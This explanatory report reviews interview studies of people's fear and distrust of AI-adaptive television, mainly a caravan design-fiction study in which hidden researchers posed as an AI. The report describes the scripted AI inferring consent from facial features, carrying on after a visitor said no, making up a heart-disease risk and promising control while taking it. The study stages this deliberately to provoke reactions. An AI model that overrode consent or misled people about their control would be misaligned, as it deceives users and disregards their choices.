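# Fear, loss of control and distrust of AI-driven adaptive media in the home: what interview studies report

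## Adaptive media in the home and what interviews can show about them

Adaptive media are films, television programmes or audio whose content or physical setting a system changes to suit the audience, using data about them. The system might change the music, the order of scenes or the ending, or dim the living room lamps when night falls on the screen. The BBC's research department and several British universities have built demonstrations since the mid-2010s, but few people have met such a system outside an exhibition. Much of the evidence about how people feel therefore comes from interviews held after demonstrations, as in a British study of 50 people who went into a caravan to watch television apparently run by AI.

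### From suggesting programmes to changing them

When digital television brought more channels than anyone could browse, developers built programme guides that ranked what was on for each viewer. In *Experiencing the Future Mundane*, Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues (2024) describe the two methods behind these guides. One suggests programmes similar to those the viewer has already watched, and the other suggests what people with similar habits have watched. Both need a profile of the viewer, and streaming services still depend on such profiles. Neither method changes the programme itself, so two neighbours who get different suggestions still see the same film if they both choose it.

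Interactive stories went further by letting the viewer choose what happens. The best-known example is *Bandersnatch*, a 2018 Netflix episode of *Black Mirror* in which the viewer makes decisions for a young programmer who is turning a fantasy novel into a video game. According to *Making a Room for the IoT*, by Lindley, Gradinar and colleagues, viewers have ten seconds for each choice before the software makes a default one, and the quickest route through the story takes 40 minutes, compared with a reported average of 90. The programme differs from one household to the next, but everyone watching knows when the story branched and who made the choice.

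In the most far-reaching form of adaptive media, AI uses data about viewers to alter the programme without their pressing anything. The BBC tried a version of this in 2016. As The Next Web (2016) reported, a screenwriter wrote a short drama with several beginnings and endings, and the makers prepared alternative soundtracks and colour treatments. A web application then used data on each viewer's interests, personality and taste in music to choose a path through the material. Lindley and colleagues use the name "perceptive media" for programmes that change subtly, without any noticeable interaction with the audience. A viewer may not realise that a change took place, let alone which piece of data caused it. Most of the unease about control that people voice in interviews concerns systems of this kind, rather than programmes like *Bandersnatch*, in which viewers make the choices themselves.

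### One scene assembled two ways

Software can rearrange a programme only if it has access to its separate parts. Producers normally mix picture, speech and music into a single recording. In object-based media, they keep parts such as shots, music and captions separate and add a description of how they relate, so that software can assemble them differently for each viewer and the programme still makes sense.

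In *The Break Up*, a short drama that BBC Research and Development commissioned, two people whose abusive relationship has broken down meet in a café to attempt a reconciliation. The producers could, for example, store the café scene as one recording of the conversation, two pieces of music, two colour treatments and two closing shots. Two neighbouring households would then watch the same conversation, but the software could give one of them slow piano music, cold blue colours and a closing shot of one of the pair walking out alone, and the other livelier music, warm colours and a closing shot of both still at the table.

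Ofcom's *Object-based media report* (2021), which the company Macroblock and the School of Digital Arts wrote for the British communications regulator, calls these parts layers and chunks. Layers play together or are alternatives for the same moment, like the music and colour in the café. Chunks play in sequence, like the closing shots. The report gives the example of a football match with one stream of pictures and three commentaries, one for each side and one neutral. The viewer can pick a commentary from a menu, or the software can pick one using data that the viewer or the device supplies. The same pieces can therefore be used in a programme that the viewer steers or one that AI steers.

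Some uses of adaptive media have little to do with taste. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (Coulton, Lindley and colleagues, 2019), which has the same main title as the 2024 paper, mentions shortened catch-up versions of soap operas and sound mixes for people who are hard of hearing. The subtitles that the BBC introduced in 1979, which viewers could switch on through teletext, were arguably the first object of this kind.

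The café scene has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Ten scenes built the same way give 8 to the power of 10, or more than a billion, versions of one short film. Nobody can prepare and store them all in advance, so a device in the home or a computer in the network has to assemble each version on demand. *Use Case and Challenges for the Deployment of Object-Based Media* (Ramdhany, Race and King, 2026), a working draft by engineers at the BBC and Lancaster University, sets out what networks would need for this. As of March 2026, the draft left the parts on saving bandwidth and reducing delay for later versions.

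### What is on sale in late 2026

Media recommendation is widespread, and generative AI is now part of it. *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming* (Lazzaro, 2026) reported in September that Netflix uses AI to personalise both its recommendations and its advertising. *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App* (Cobb, 2026) reported that the company added AI Discover to its television app in early November. *Netflix launches new AI discover option to find what to watch* (Moss, 2026) described the feature as a test with a limited group of US subscribers, who pick a theme such as "Scare Me" or "Family Movie Night" and get matching titles.

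AI assistants have also reached the television set. Google's assistant, Gemini for TV, finds programmes and answers spoken questions in twelve countries, according to Google's undated help page *Do more with Gemini for TV*. In the United States it also makes narrated visual explanations of educational topics on request. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini's new natural language TV voice control finally starts rolling out*, reported in June that owners of some TCL televisions could ask it to brighten a dark scene or clear up muffled dialogue, with other Google TV devices due to follow 60 days later. The assistant can thus adjust picture and sound, and even make a short programme, for a single household, but only when somebody in the room asks. Whether to have the assistant at all is less clearly the owner's choice, because it has no on/off switch of its own and getting rid of it means removing the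 television from Google Home, the company's system for managing household devices.

AI-generated video is also on general release. Barmack (2026), in *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back*, reported in October on a series on Amazon's Prime Video, and C21Media's *AI-produced British sitcom No Big Deal launches on YouTube* is about a comedy that a human wrote and AI produced. However, making a programme with AI differs from adapting it to its viewers, because AI can replace cameras and sets without any data about who is watching.

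Interactive drama has meanwhile declined. Netflix dropped 20 of its 24 interactive titles seven years after releasing its first one. GamesRadar+'s *Netflix is removing 20 interactive movies and shows* reports the company's explanation that the technology had "served its purpose" and had become limiting. Netflix scheduled the last two, including *Bandersnatch*, for removal on 12 May 2025, according to Moore's *'Black Mirror: Bandersnatch' and 'Unbreakable Kimmy Schmidt' Interactive Specials Leaving Netflix*.

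As of early December 2026, no service that rewrites whole programmes for each household using data about its members appears to be on sale. The clearest sign of commercial interest is a Google patent filing that Koebler (2026) described on 23 November in *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel*. The channel would show AI-generated programmes based on a viewer's demographic data and viewing history, with the viewer as the main character and advertisements inserted into the story. Koebler points out that technology companies often patent things they never build. Advertising is further along. Meta already lets advertisers generate many slightly different versions of an advertisement and shows each version to the users most likely to react to it. Ofcom found a similar imbalance in 2021, when only targeted advertisements had a strong business case and other uses in mainstream programmes remained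 very limited.

People interviewed about adaptive media therefore know related technologies well. They have had years of recommendations and targeted advertisements, and some of them control their televisions by voice. But they have never used adaptive media at home, so asking what they think of it without first introducing it would mostly produce guesses.

### Giving people something to react to

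One way around this is design fiction, in which designers build a tangible piece of imagined future technology for people to react to. The approach borrows from cinema. The gesture-controlled computer in the film *Minority Report* (2002) did not exist as a product, but it looked like something anyone could operate because the characters used it as an ordinary tool and it fitted what audiences already knew about computers. Designers mix real and invented parts, such as working smart lamps and a fake face scanner, and set them in an everyday room where visitors can sit down and use them.

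Researchers often simulate the intelligence of these systems. In a Wizard of Oz study, hidden people operate a system that participants believe is automatic. Researchers can then study how people respond to a system that nobody has yet built, but they learn little about how well a real one would perform, because the hidden operators may be more tactful than software, or slower.

Even with a convincing fiction, people find it hard to say what they expect of an activity they never think about. Someone who switches on a film assumes it was finished before they sat down, but would be unlikely to mention this if an interviewer asked what they want from television. Sociologists call such an unspoken assumption about how an everyday activity works, and should work, a background expectancy. Harold Garfinkel, the American sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, the study of everyday reasoning, observed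 that people asked directly about their background expectancies have little or nothing to say. He addressed this with breaching experiments, which disrupt a familiar situation so that people voice the expectations they normally leave unspoken.

In the first of these experiments, Garfinkel told students to start an ordinary conversation with an acquaintance and insist that the person clarify commonplace remarks. One woman mentioned to a student in her car pool that she had had a flat tyre on the way to work the day before. The student asked what she meant by a flat tyre. The woman looked stunned for a moment, then replied with some hostility that "a flat tyre is a flat tyre" and that it was a crazy question. Twenty-three students reported 25 such encounters, and all went similarly. Other people asked whether the student was ill, or told the student to drop dead.

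The anger is informative because the students had earlier written down ordinary conversations with their own partners and found them full of vague remarks that nobody stopped to clarify. Each partner filled the gaps from their shared history, or waited for the next sentence to make the last one clear. The woman with the flat tyre was relying on the student to do the same. She probably could not have stated that rule if asked, but she enforced it at once when the student broke it, and she treated the breach as a fault in the student. Such an expectancy is partly a moral view of how other people ought to behave.

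Crabtree and colleagues combine breaching experiments with design fiction. They argue that a breaching experiment does not have to upset anybody. It needs a familiar scene, such as watching television, and something in the scene that calls into question what everyone knows about how it works, and a design fiction can supply both. Their argument is persuasive on how to get people talking, but the method gives researchers a good deal of influence over what people talk about, because they choose which part of the evening to make strange. If participants react with fear, the staging may be partly responsible. One short encounter also cannot show whether an expectation would survive a year of use. Programme recommendations, for example, were once a novelty and no longer surprise anyone, although a question about a flat tyre will presumably always sound odd.

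### What the interviews can establish

Most of the studies of adaptive media and household AI use semi-structured interviews or focus groups. A semi-structured interview starts from set questions but follows what the participant brings up. Ofcom's report draws on interviews of this kind, held in early 2021 with 31 people from broadcasters, production companies, universities and technology firms, who gave their own views and were also presented with new ideas. In a focus group, a moderator guides a discussion among several people, often six to ten. Members have to answer one another's reasons, which can bring out arguments that someone interviewed alone would not need to make, but a confident speaker can also sway the others. Workshops add a task to the discussion, such as judging a set of scenarios.

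Interviews are good at finding the range of views people hold and the reasons behind them. If one person in ten has a particular worry about adaptive television and would voice it in an interview, the chance that 50 people picked at random include nobody with that worry is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. Fifty interviews will therefore turn up nearly every common concern and many uncommon ones, including some the researchers would not have thought to put in a questionnaire. Interviews can also show that two people who both say they dislike adaptive television object to different things, one to the data collection and the other to no longer being able to discuss the same film with friends.

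The same 50 people are a poor basis for saying how common a view is in the wider population, so a finding that "most participants" distrusted a system describes only those participants. If half of them voiced the worry, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 64 per cent of the population. That range assumes a random sample, but people who try a demonstration at a festival or a gallery have chosen to do so, and are probably more curious about technology than those who walk past. Visitors interviewed in twos and threes also prompt one another, so their answers are not independent. Somebody who never mentions privacy in an open conversation may still care about it a great deal and have been talking about something else.

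Interviews also record what people say they would do. Someone who tells a researcher that they would never have such a system at home has given a reason that others can evaluate. Finding out whether the same person would return a new television because it came with an assistant requires sales figures and studies of people who already own the devices.

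## Watching AI-run television in a caravan: what people felt

In May and June 2023, Crabtree and colleagues invited people into a caravan furnished as a living room to watch a short drama that an AI would supposedly adapt to them. The caravan was parked near a café at Media City in Salford, a centre of British television production, and then near another at the Bath Digital Festival, a community event about new technology. The researchers interviewed 50 visitors as they came out. They report that many enjoyed the experience, but visitors also called it weird, unnerving and scary, for reasons more specific than a general dislike of new technology.

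### The caravan and its visitors

Pilling, Coulton and colleagues (2022), in *Experiencing mundane AI futures*, describe an earlier outing, to the World Museum in Liverpool in August 2021. They used a caravan because it can stop wherever people already are, whereas a mock living room in a gallery or university reaches a limited audience. The caravan gave them a little over five square metres, about half the space of their previous installations. Lancaster University, which ran the project with the University of Nottingham and the BBC's research department, describes the result as a "living room of the future" that mixes real products with invented ones. By May 2022, when the team parked on a street in Manchester, the experience differed substantially from the Liverpool version, according to *Taking your research on the road* (2022), a post by Imagination Lancaster, the university's design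 research studio.

For the 2023 study, the researchers recruited people entering and leaving the two cafés, 30 over three days in Salford and 20 over two days in Bath. They included media workers, technology developers, students, university staff and people having a day out. Anyone could watch the show without joining the research. Participants spent about 10 minutes on consent, about 20 minutes inside the caravan and about 15 minutes answering questions, together with anyone they had come with.

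All the participants had a smartphone and many had a smart speaker, though only a few had a smart television. One programmed Raspberry Pis, the cheap miniature computers popular with hobbyists. Unfamiliarity with technology in general therefore probably doesn't explain their unease. Their jobs may matter more, because somebody who makes television at Media City has a professional stake in whether software can do the editing. The published quotations are labelled with a participant number and a venue but no occupation, so readers can't tell which came from people who work in television.

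*How to Analyse Interviews* (Crabtree, 2026) lists the 13 questions the interviewers worked from. Five are about the visit: how it went, what the person liked, what they disliked, whether they understood that AI was controlling the experience, and how they felt about that. The other eight are mostly about having such technology at home and controlling it. Under the list, the team wrote a reminder to ask "why, why, why?"

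### From the signs to the receipt

Visitors entered a warmly lit room that looked ordinary until they read the signs notifying them of AI and facial recognition in the caravan. A deck of cards on the shelf described the data behind the AI. From the cards and signs, visitors learned that AI ran every device in the room and would use what it gathered from them to personalise their experience. The system would erase their data afterwards, but the AI would keep what it had learned from them. The television showed genuine air-quality readings from a fan, which the team had included to reassure people worried about COVID-19, but nearly everything that followed was fake.

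A countdown from five appeared on the screen, and a man's voice thanked the visitors for waiting. Pilling and colleagues had modelled the voice on HAL 9000, the soft-spoken computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of a spaceship's crew. They chose HAL to draw attention to how voice assistants seem cleverer than they are, but the choice could have contributed to the fear of AI that people described in the study.

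Crabtree and colleagues print a transcript of about seven minutes of what came next, assembled from three audiences to show what a typical visit was like. The voice explained that it would gather data through sensors and look for patterns in how the visitors might behave, and that it would be as clear as possible so that none of this felt "creepy or intrusive". It asked whether they ever worried about what other people did with their data, and they said they did. It then promised that all personal data would stay in the room and that the arrangement would put them "in the driving seat". One visitor remarked, "I feel like it listens but doesn't understand."

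Then a cupboard under the television opened, and a robotic arm came out and pointed a camera at the sofa. One visitor saw her face on the screen, overlaid with the lines of a face scan. She called it scary and said "my privacy has been compromised". She also guessed that the picture was a loop and waved at the screen, apparently to test it. The voice told her that it had been scanning her face since she arrived, "and very nice it is too". When the arm turned to her companion, the companion protested, "Just you, not me!"

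The voice then said that facial analysis showed the two visitors disliked how it sounded, so it tried a female voice and another male one before going back to its own. It then concluded from their "generally agreeable features" that they consented to further profiling. One visitor answered, "No. I was worried." The voice asked, "Yes?", the other visitor said yes, and the session continued as though both had agreed.

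As part of the supposed profiling, the voice said that facial features suggested "a sucker for a romantic story". One of the visitors cheerfully agreed and wondered how the system knew, although the guess would fit many people in any audience. The voice also said that it had compared a face profile with a health service database and found a medium to high risk of heart disease within ten years. It recommended a walk. The visitors laughed and blamed a pizza. Nobody in the transcript asked how data that never left the room had been checked against a health service database.

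The voice then began what it called "meaningful consent procedures". Visitors who wanted to withdraw had to hold their thumbs up, which normally means yes, and the pair needed a moment to work out what each answer would do. The design had included bad choices like this from early on. In the Liverpool version, a visitor who refused would be told that the experience would be poorer, or that they would miss the video but could leave through the gift shop. Pilling and colleagues wanted people to notice how little choice most consent systems offer. None of the 75 people who took part over two days in Liverpool refused. The researchers suggest that the setting or the beguiling quality of a voice may explain this, though a simpler reason could be that people had come to see the show.

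A demonstration of the room followed. When a lorry made a loud noise, the visitors asked each other whether it came from inside or outside. Then the smart-glass windows turned from opaque to clear and back. The fan blew on the visitors and the lamps changed colour. A printer on a side panel produced a slip for one of the visitors to sign. "I don't want to sign for that heart disease thing," one said before signing.

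Visitors then watched the drama, *A Few Moments*. The lamps matched the colours of each scene, and when wind blew the main character's hair, the fan blew the viewers' hair too. Visitors were meant to believe that their profile had decided the music and the ending. They couldn't tell this from the ending itself, so captions along the bottom of the screen marked the moments when the system was supposedly collecting or using data. During the drama, people chatted as they would in front of any television, asking what the story was about or where they had seen an actor before. When it finished, the printer produced a receipt listing the data that had supposedly shaped their version and how the system had used that data.

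### The people outside

Researchers sat outside the caravan, watched and listened through a camera and a microphone in the front wall, and chose what would happen next. There was no AI, facial recognition or profile, and the caravan ran on a closed network that needed no internet connection.

They had written the session in a modified version of Twine, a free tool for making branching stories. According to Future Mundane's *Caravan Intro*, the team's own software documentation, a program then runs the finished script as a state machine, which is always at one point in the script and moves to another when a particular event occurs, setting off speech, lamps, fan or windows as it goes. The operators monitored and controlled this from a web page. If a visitor grimaced at the voice, for instance, an operator could select the passage in which the voice changes, and it would look to the visitor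 as if the machine had detected the grimace.

The researchers did not tell participants any of this during or after the visit, so a visitor could go home believing that a camera had detected a risk of heart disease from their face.

Humans were choosing the AI's lines, and some visitors found it more human than they had expected, or than any AI they had encountered before.

Other visitors came close to the truth. They found the experience random, rudimentary or less personal than promised, and could not tell how much of it was scripted. A few thought somebody was behind the AI and that it was more like people talking through machines. Crabtree and colleagues nevertheless maintain that nobody took the visit for mere fiction and that even the doubters experienced it as real. This is hard to reconcile with talk of staging and theatre unless "real" has a modest meaning, such as that visitors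 could imagine a company selling a similar system. Doubters who found it real in that sense could still give serious answers. But they could not report how it feels to be watched by a machine, because they thought people were watching.

### What people enjoyed

Visitors who liked the experience called it cool, playful, funny and engaging, and they enjoyed being in a futuristic living room that adapted to them. In the transcript, visitors mostly praised things they could see and feel, saying "wow" about the windows and "beautiful" about the fan, while their nervous remarks were mostly about the camera and the face scan. People can easily see why a lamp turns blue during a blue scene, but they have to guess why a camera moves towards their face and what it has found.

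It is unclear how participants' enjoyment compared with their unease. In the study, published online in *Human-Computer Interaction* in March 2025, Crabtree and colleagues report "some discomfort" about the visit and say that many participants found adaptive media interesting and enjoyable. In a later publication, Crabtree describes the reactions to the visit as "quite negative" and says they followed much the same line of reasoning. Neither publication gives the number of people who reacted in each way.

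### Machines that speak and analyse

Three people in Bath, who were interviewed together and heard one another's answers, gave the fullest published answer about the visit. P16B called the experience crazy, imagined a future in which every machine speaks, and said "it's a little bit afraid for me." P17B thought the room was cool but could not relate to a machine that announced what they liked. P18B agreed and singled out the moment when the voice changed in response to their faces.

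P16B feared a world in which such machines are everywhere, and doesn't seem to have been troubled by anything the caravan itself did. Other participants were a little afraid of machines that analyse what people do as well as talk to them. One did not want to be part of such a world because it scared them. Another said that the visit "did nothing to alleviate my fear of AI", so this person was evidently afraid before the visit. That is unsurprising for the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old and AI was constantly in the news.

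The robotic arm frightened people in a more ordinary way. A camera that comes out of a cupboard would startle most people, and in the transcript the alarm soon gives way to jokes. An owner would probably get used to it after a week. Unease about what a machine infers from one's face may not wear off in the same way, because the machine can infer something new every evening.

### Not knowing what it saw

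P18B expressed this unease by asking, "What did they see on my face to react like this?" P18B was looking for the cause in their own behaviour, but it had played no part. An operator had triggered the change of voice, and no software had analysed anybody's face.

If a friend says "you don't like my coat", you can usually work out why, by remembering that you frowned or by asking what gave it away. The voice announced that the visitors disliked it without saying what had led to that conclusion. P18B lacked legibility, the designers' term for how far people can see what data a system collects, what it does with the data and why it acted as it did.

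One aim of the caravan was legibility, which the signs, captions and receipt were meant to provide. P18B knew that a camera was pointing at their face, since the arm had made this obvious, and knew what the system had supposedly decided, but not how it got from one to the other. Telling people about data collection without explaining how the system reaches its conclusions may therefore make them more anxious, because it gives them something to wonder about and no way to find the answer. One remark cannot establish this, but it fits the rest of the session, in which the voice keeps announcing what it has found out and hardly ever says how.

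### "I can't relate to that"

Participant P17B said it was cool to have a custom-designed living room in which machines could make people more comfortable, "but it's not on an emotional level". The participant then asked what they were doing there, listening to a machine that was "telling me what I like" and even what they wanted to be.

P17B's comment contains two complaints. The first is that the machine is attentive without feeling anything, an impression that a warmer voice might soften. The second is that the machine makes a judgement that P17B regards as their own to make. Neither a warmer voice nor greater accuracy would help with that. Someone who loves romantic stories and hears this from a television may be more annoyed than someone the television is wrong about, who can at least laugh it off. The visitor in the transcript who happily admitted to loving romances shows that not everyone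 minds.

Streaming services also infer what people like, but they present the result as a row of titles that the viewer can ignore. In the caravan, a voice told people to their faces what the system had inferred about them, and the system then played a film supposedly based on it. Part of the difference comes from the script, which the researchers wrote to be cheeky. Actual adaptive media would more likely choose the music and the ending without telling the viewer, and P17B would have had nothing to object to. Crabtree and colleagues gave the system a voice, captions and a receipt because they expected its workings to be invisible in a finished product. People were therefore reacting to the principle of adaptive media, which they might well reject on learning of it, rather than to an ordinary evening with it.

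### Doubting what is real, and losing the common programme

One participant asked, "How will we ever know what is real in the future?" Another did not know what to trust. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the experience disrupted participants' sense of reality, but that is a large claim to base on such short remarks. The speakers may have been thinking of faked video, or reacting to how odd it was to talk to a television.

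Adaptive media gives one definite reason for such doubts. Someone who is unsure what happened in an ordinary programme can play it again, read a review or ask a friend who saw it. If every household gets its own version, the reviewer and the friend may describe something different, and playing it again may not bring back the same scene. This hardly matters for a short romantic drama, but it would matter a great deal for a news bulletin or a documentary, neither of which was shown in the caravan.

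One participant objected to personalisation on social grounds, saying that a programme made to suit them was "not a positive" because "I'm interested in watching the same show". In the original study, the speaker goes on to welcome discussing the show with someone "who has a completely different experience". When Crabtree quotes the remark again, he inserts a "not", which makes such a discussion something the speaker wants to avoid. The original wording also makes sense if the different experience is the other person's life rather than their version of the programme. On either reading, the speaker wanted the programme to be the same for everybody.

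They had not lost that in the caravan. Up to three people sat on one sofa, watched the same film and chatted about it as they would at home. The speaker was thinking of a later conversation outside the room, like one between the two households in the café example, where one has seen somebody walk out alone and the other has seen the couple still at their table. Streaming has already ended many of the evenings when everyone watched the same episode at the same hour, but people who watch it on different days can still discuss it.

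This objection also has the least to do with AI or data. A system that kept viewers' data private, explained each decision and followed its owner's instructions would still show two friends different endings. It might answer P18B's question about what it had seen, and perhaps P17B's complaint too if it waited for instructions. For friends to watch the same programme, there would have to be a standard version, and enough of them would have to choose it.

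### Who was in control

Participants also told the interviewers that they felt "weird" and "odd" because the AI was in control, even though it insisted that they were and that it was only responding to their behaviour. They were right about the session. The voice promised them control, but then inferred their consent from their features, set the terms on which they could withdraw it and picked the drama. They could say yes or no at several points, but "no" did not reliably change anything. Because the AI took charge while assuring them of the opposite, they also had reason to doubt whatever else it told them, including its promise that their data would never leave the room.

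The interviewers partly prompted the talk of control. Their list included a question about whether participants understood that AI was controlling the experience, and one interviewer asked how it felt "that there was something taking control". Anyone who answered was likely to talk about control and to assume an AI had it. But no question on the list mentions the voice's promise to keep visitors in control, and participants noticed that contradiction themselves.

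## The caravan study: companies, control and having it at home

After asking about the visit, the interviewers asked participants how they would feel about having this technology at home. Several answered by talking about devices they already owned. P4M, in Salford, sighed and said of the smart devices in the house, "I try and forget about it". Crabtree later grouped such remarks under the heading "the future is already here". Participants kept returning to life with existing devices, whatever the question, although the interviewers had not set out to ask about it.

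### What people took as settled

Participants assumed companies already knew nearly everything about them. One said their data was "being collected a million different ways already". Others said that Google overhears whatever people say, that companies have their heart rate every second of the day, and that AI already controls the news, songs and offers they see. These remarks are evidence only of what participants believe, not of what companies do, but people with such beliefs have little reason to be surprised by a television that also collects data.

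P3M called the arrangement "part of the covenant we have now", in which people let others record a certain amount about them in return for being able to take part in daily life. P3M reasoned that somebody tracks and analyses every purchase not made in cash, so privacy depends on how far off the grid a person is willing to live. Crabtree and colleagues adopted the word and concluded that participants generally accepted a "new social covenant" of this kind.

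The remarks behind that conclusion express rather different attitudes. P3M described a bargain and was "not overly worried" about it. Another participant thought people had "just given up the fight" and added that they still cared but could do nothing, which sounds more like defeat. P4M had got used to it. A new device was a bit frightening for a while, and then P4M forgot what it was doing. P10M said that people consent by plugging the devices in, but doubted whether they know what they are consenting to.

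People who have willingly made a bargain may accept another on similar terms, but those who were forced to give in may refuse as soon as they can. They could refuse adaptive television because nobody needs it.

### Why most would still refuse it at home

Crabtree and colleagues report that "the vast majority" of participants were not inclined to have adaptive media at home, but give no figure. Two participants left room to change their minds. One said that using personal data to personalise entertainment was "probably a step too far for me at the moment", and another said the technology had "yet to prove itself to be reliable and trustworthy".

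It may be reasonable to accept tracking by a phone but refuse it from a television, because giving up a phone would mean giving up a good part of ordinary life, while refusing an adaptive television only means watching films as people always have. One participant, who said "we're cyborgs already", relied on technology to find the way and plan the day. P6M disliked the idea of a smart speaker because it puts a microphone in the house, but saw that this was hard to square with carrying a phone with the same capability everywhere, and concluded that "it's either all or nothing I guess". Most participants evidently thought they could still draw a line somewhere.

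For many of them, whether sharing data was acceptable depended on who would get it. P30M liked lighting that makes films and games more immersive, and mentioned Philips Hue smart lamps, which are already on sale, but was anxious about the data gathering. Participants wanted to know who was collecting the data and who would buy it, since selling data is "how the model works". They considered the existing controls on third parties "not good enough". One was happy for the system to share data with devices that tailored the experience, "but not other third parties or services".

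The interviewers asked whether participants would let AI build a profile of them and share it with third parties, who would then offer them personalised services. Crabtree still counts profiling among the topics that went beyond the questions. That is generous, since the interviewers had raised it, but participants did take it further. They spoke of their own "commodification" and were uncomfortable with any more profiling, even in return for personalised programmes.

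Participants believed that their devices were always listening, but the camera in the caravan bothered them in a different way. One person disliked the thought that machines could read their face and know "how I feel during the day". The face scan in the caravan took only minutes, whereas a camera in a living room would stay there after the film. Most people would also find it harder to hide their feelings from a camera for a whole evening than to keep quiet near a microphone.

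Some participants worried that a system that uses data from household devices to decide what to show people could change how those people see the world. One asked how anyone would know "where the truth lies". To take a hypothetical case, if a family watched a lot of crime drama and the system filled its local news with burglaries to match, the family might come to believe that burglary was rising in the neighbourhood. The caravan showed no news, so participants were probably drawing on what they knew of recommendations and social media.

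Another participant did not want to "farm out my human experience" and feared "the degradation of our own free will". These are strong fears to have about a change of background music, and viewers don't choose the music or ending of an ordinary film either. But a director makes the same choice for everybody, while an adaptive system tries to work out what a particular viewer would like. That viewer may then come across fewer things they would never have picked but might have enjoyed. Other participants' wish to go on exploring "other stuff" suggests that they had something like this in mind.

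One participant objected for a reason unrelated to data, saying that the newer a technology is, the more likely it is to fail, and that failure is expensive. None of the questions on the interviewers' list is about cost, so the participant raised it independently. The worry would apply to almost any new household device and should fade as products mature, but it is reasonable when watching a film in the living room involves lamps, a fan, a camera and four electrically controlled windows.

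### From distrust to "it's fine"

Participants differed in how much they trusted the companies that might sell adaptive media. One distrustful participant said that "Company A can be bought out by company B" and asked where the data would be then. A sceptical participant wondered whether companies gather data "to make money off you" or "specifically to improve your experience". An unworried participant said that if the data went to companies they had bought from before and trusted, "I'd be like, oh, it's fine."

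A company would have to win over each of them differently. A business that charges for its service and sells no data might satisfy the sceptic. The sanguine participant needs only a familiar name. A good reputation would not reassure the distrustful participant, because company B may have different policies and company A's customers have no say in the sale. That person would be safe only if company A had never held the data or had deleted it before the sale.

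Crabtree and colleagues stress that the sanguine answer was conditional. Participants were willing to trust companies with "good intentions" when handing over data clearly improved their lives, but most were not convinced that the market had their "best interests" at heart.

Some participants could not trust that the caravan had no connection to a large corporation that wanted to exploit them. One said they now assume almost everything is connected to the internet and to some corporation. The caravan had no such corporate connection and worked without the internet, but visitors could not check this. A company that kept all data in the home could expect the same disbelief unless somebody independent confirmed that it did so.

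### "Mine and not the company's"

P5M quite liked the idea of having adaptive media at home, "as long as the AI was mine and not the company's". P5M wanted to supervise the AI and keep it under control all the time. P5M raised the condition unprompted, as the interviewer had only asked how P5M would feel about having such things at home.

Buying the device would not be enough to meet it. P1M regarded their devices as their own but called them "leaky", knowing that the data often escaped their control. One remedy is to process the data inside the home. Several of the same researchers were already pursuing this for audio before the caravan interviews. Horizon's *Adaptive Podcasts* describes a project, begun in May 2022, to process listeners' data on their own devices after feedback about privacy. *Making of an Adaptive Podcast that Engenders Trust through Data Negotiability* (Sailaja, Crabtree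 and colleagues, 2024) reports the design of a podcast that lets listeners negotiate how it uses their data. Local processing would prevent much of the leaking, but a manufacturer could still change what the AI does through a software update, so P5M might still not regard it as "mine".

Participants also wanted AI to help them choose rather than choose for them. They hoped to keep "some sort of personal curation" over what they watched. One imagined a "concierge service" that would serve them better the more it knew about them, which conflicts with the wish to share as little as possible.

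Another participant, trying to be provocative, said that nobody wants the pornography they watch to affect their recommendations on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. Crabtree and colleagues use the remark to illustrate participants' belief that AI cannot tell "right from wrong". A rule that keeps data from pornography sites away from iPlayer may be enough to prevent this, without giving a television moral judgement.

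When the interviewers turned to control, participants described the settings they wanted in some detail:

- **Everything off at first.** The system would start from a "zero base level" and share nothing until the owner opted in, one source of data at a time. One participant contrasted this with forms on which every box is already ticked.
- **Presets.** The owner could allow a particular kind of data for a particular purpose, such as ambient lighting.
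- **Approval.** The owner could decide which decisions the AI may make alone and which need permission first.
- **A list of recipients.** The owner could see who has access to the data and why, and withdraw that access.
- **Deletion and a "kill switch".** The owner could erase data, or cut the AI off from all of them at once.

One participant wanted to be able to tell the system "forget everything about me, forget you ever knew me". They said they would use such a command and that having it would encourage them to share more data. Companies that make deletion difficult may therefore get less data from people like this.

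Participants wanted explanations as well as settings. They said the system should make it "really overt", while it is running, what it records, what the data are for and when anything leaves the home. They also wanted to know afterwards how the AI had reached its decisions. P4M loved the printed receipt but wanted more detail about the conclusions the algorithm had drawn. Crabtree and colleagues infer that a privacy notice, which people see before they start, cannot provide all these explanations on its own.

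### An evening with the controls in place

A hypothetical couple who already own smart lamps and a heart-rate wristband buy an adaptive television with a camera. On the first evening, they watch *The Break Up*, the drama set in a café, with every data source turned off. They get a standard version, with the music and ending its makers chose for viewers who share no data.

The next day they allow the lamps, using a preset that lets the film control only their colour. Instructions go from the film to the lamps, so the television needs information about which lamps it can use, but not about the couple's tastes or moods. They refuse to share face data or heart rate. The system therefore cannot pick a closing shot to suit how they seem to feel, but it can offer them slow piano music or something livelier, and it changes nothing until they answer. A small display shows that the lamps are in use,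 the camera is off and no data are leaving the home. Afterwards, the receipt records that the couple chose the music, the lamps followed the film and the ending was the standard one.

Visitors to the caravan enjoyed the lamps and the fan, which can follow a film without any profile of the viewers. Much of the caravan's appeal therefore seems to have come from effects that need almost no personal data.

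Their other decisions are harder. If one of them allows the camera and the other does not, the camera has to tell them apart before it can ignore the second person, and that may already be more than the second person agreed to. Crabtree reports that participants wondered how adaptive media would handle several viewers who want different things. But the controls they asked for mostly let one person decide about their own data.

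How much a person can delete depends on what the system has kept. The caravan's AI kept what it had learned from visitors, which someone who wants the system to keep no trace of them would probably not accept. The couple can delete their preferences if these are stored in a file on their own television. But if a company has used data from their evenings to train a model that serves a million homes, deleting their records doesn't change the model.

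The settings could also become a chore. With five sources of data, four uses and three possible recipients, the couple would face 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 separate permissions. Presets would spare them most of these. One participant said that after setting what they liked, they would "willingly give up continual control", whereas P5M wanted control all the time. But people who never look at a preset again might forget what it allows, just as P4M had forgotten that some devices collected data.

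The television must also keep showing films after somebody uses the kill switch. Otherwise, the couple would lose their evening's viewing if they refused, as could happen in the Liverpool version of the caravan.

### The four requirements

Crabtree and colleagues draw four requirements from the interviews: AI should act as an assistant, people should be able to see what it does, they should have direct control over their data and the AI's decisions, and trusted people should oversee the service. Crabtree later called these "hard requirements" and said that any further topics in the interviews would not undermine them. The published interview remarks support some of the requirements better than others.

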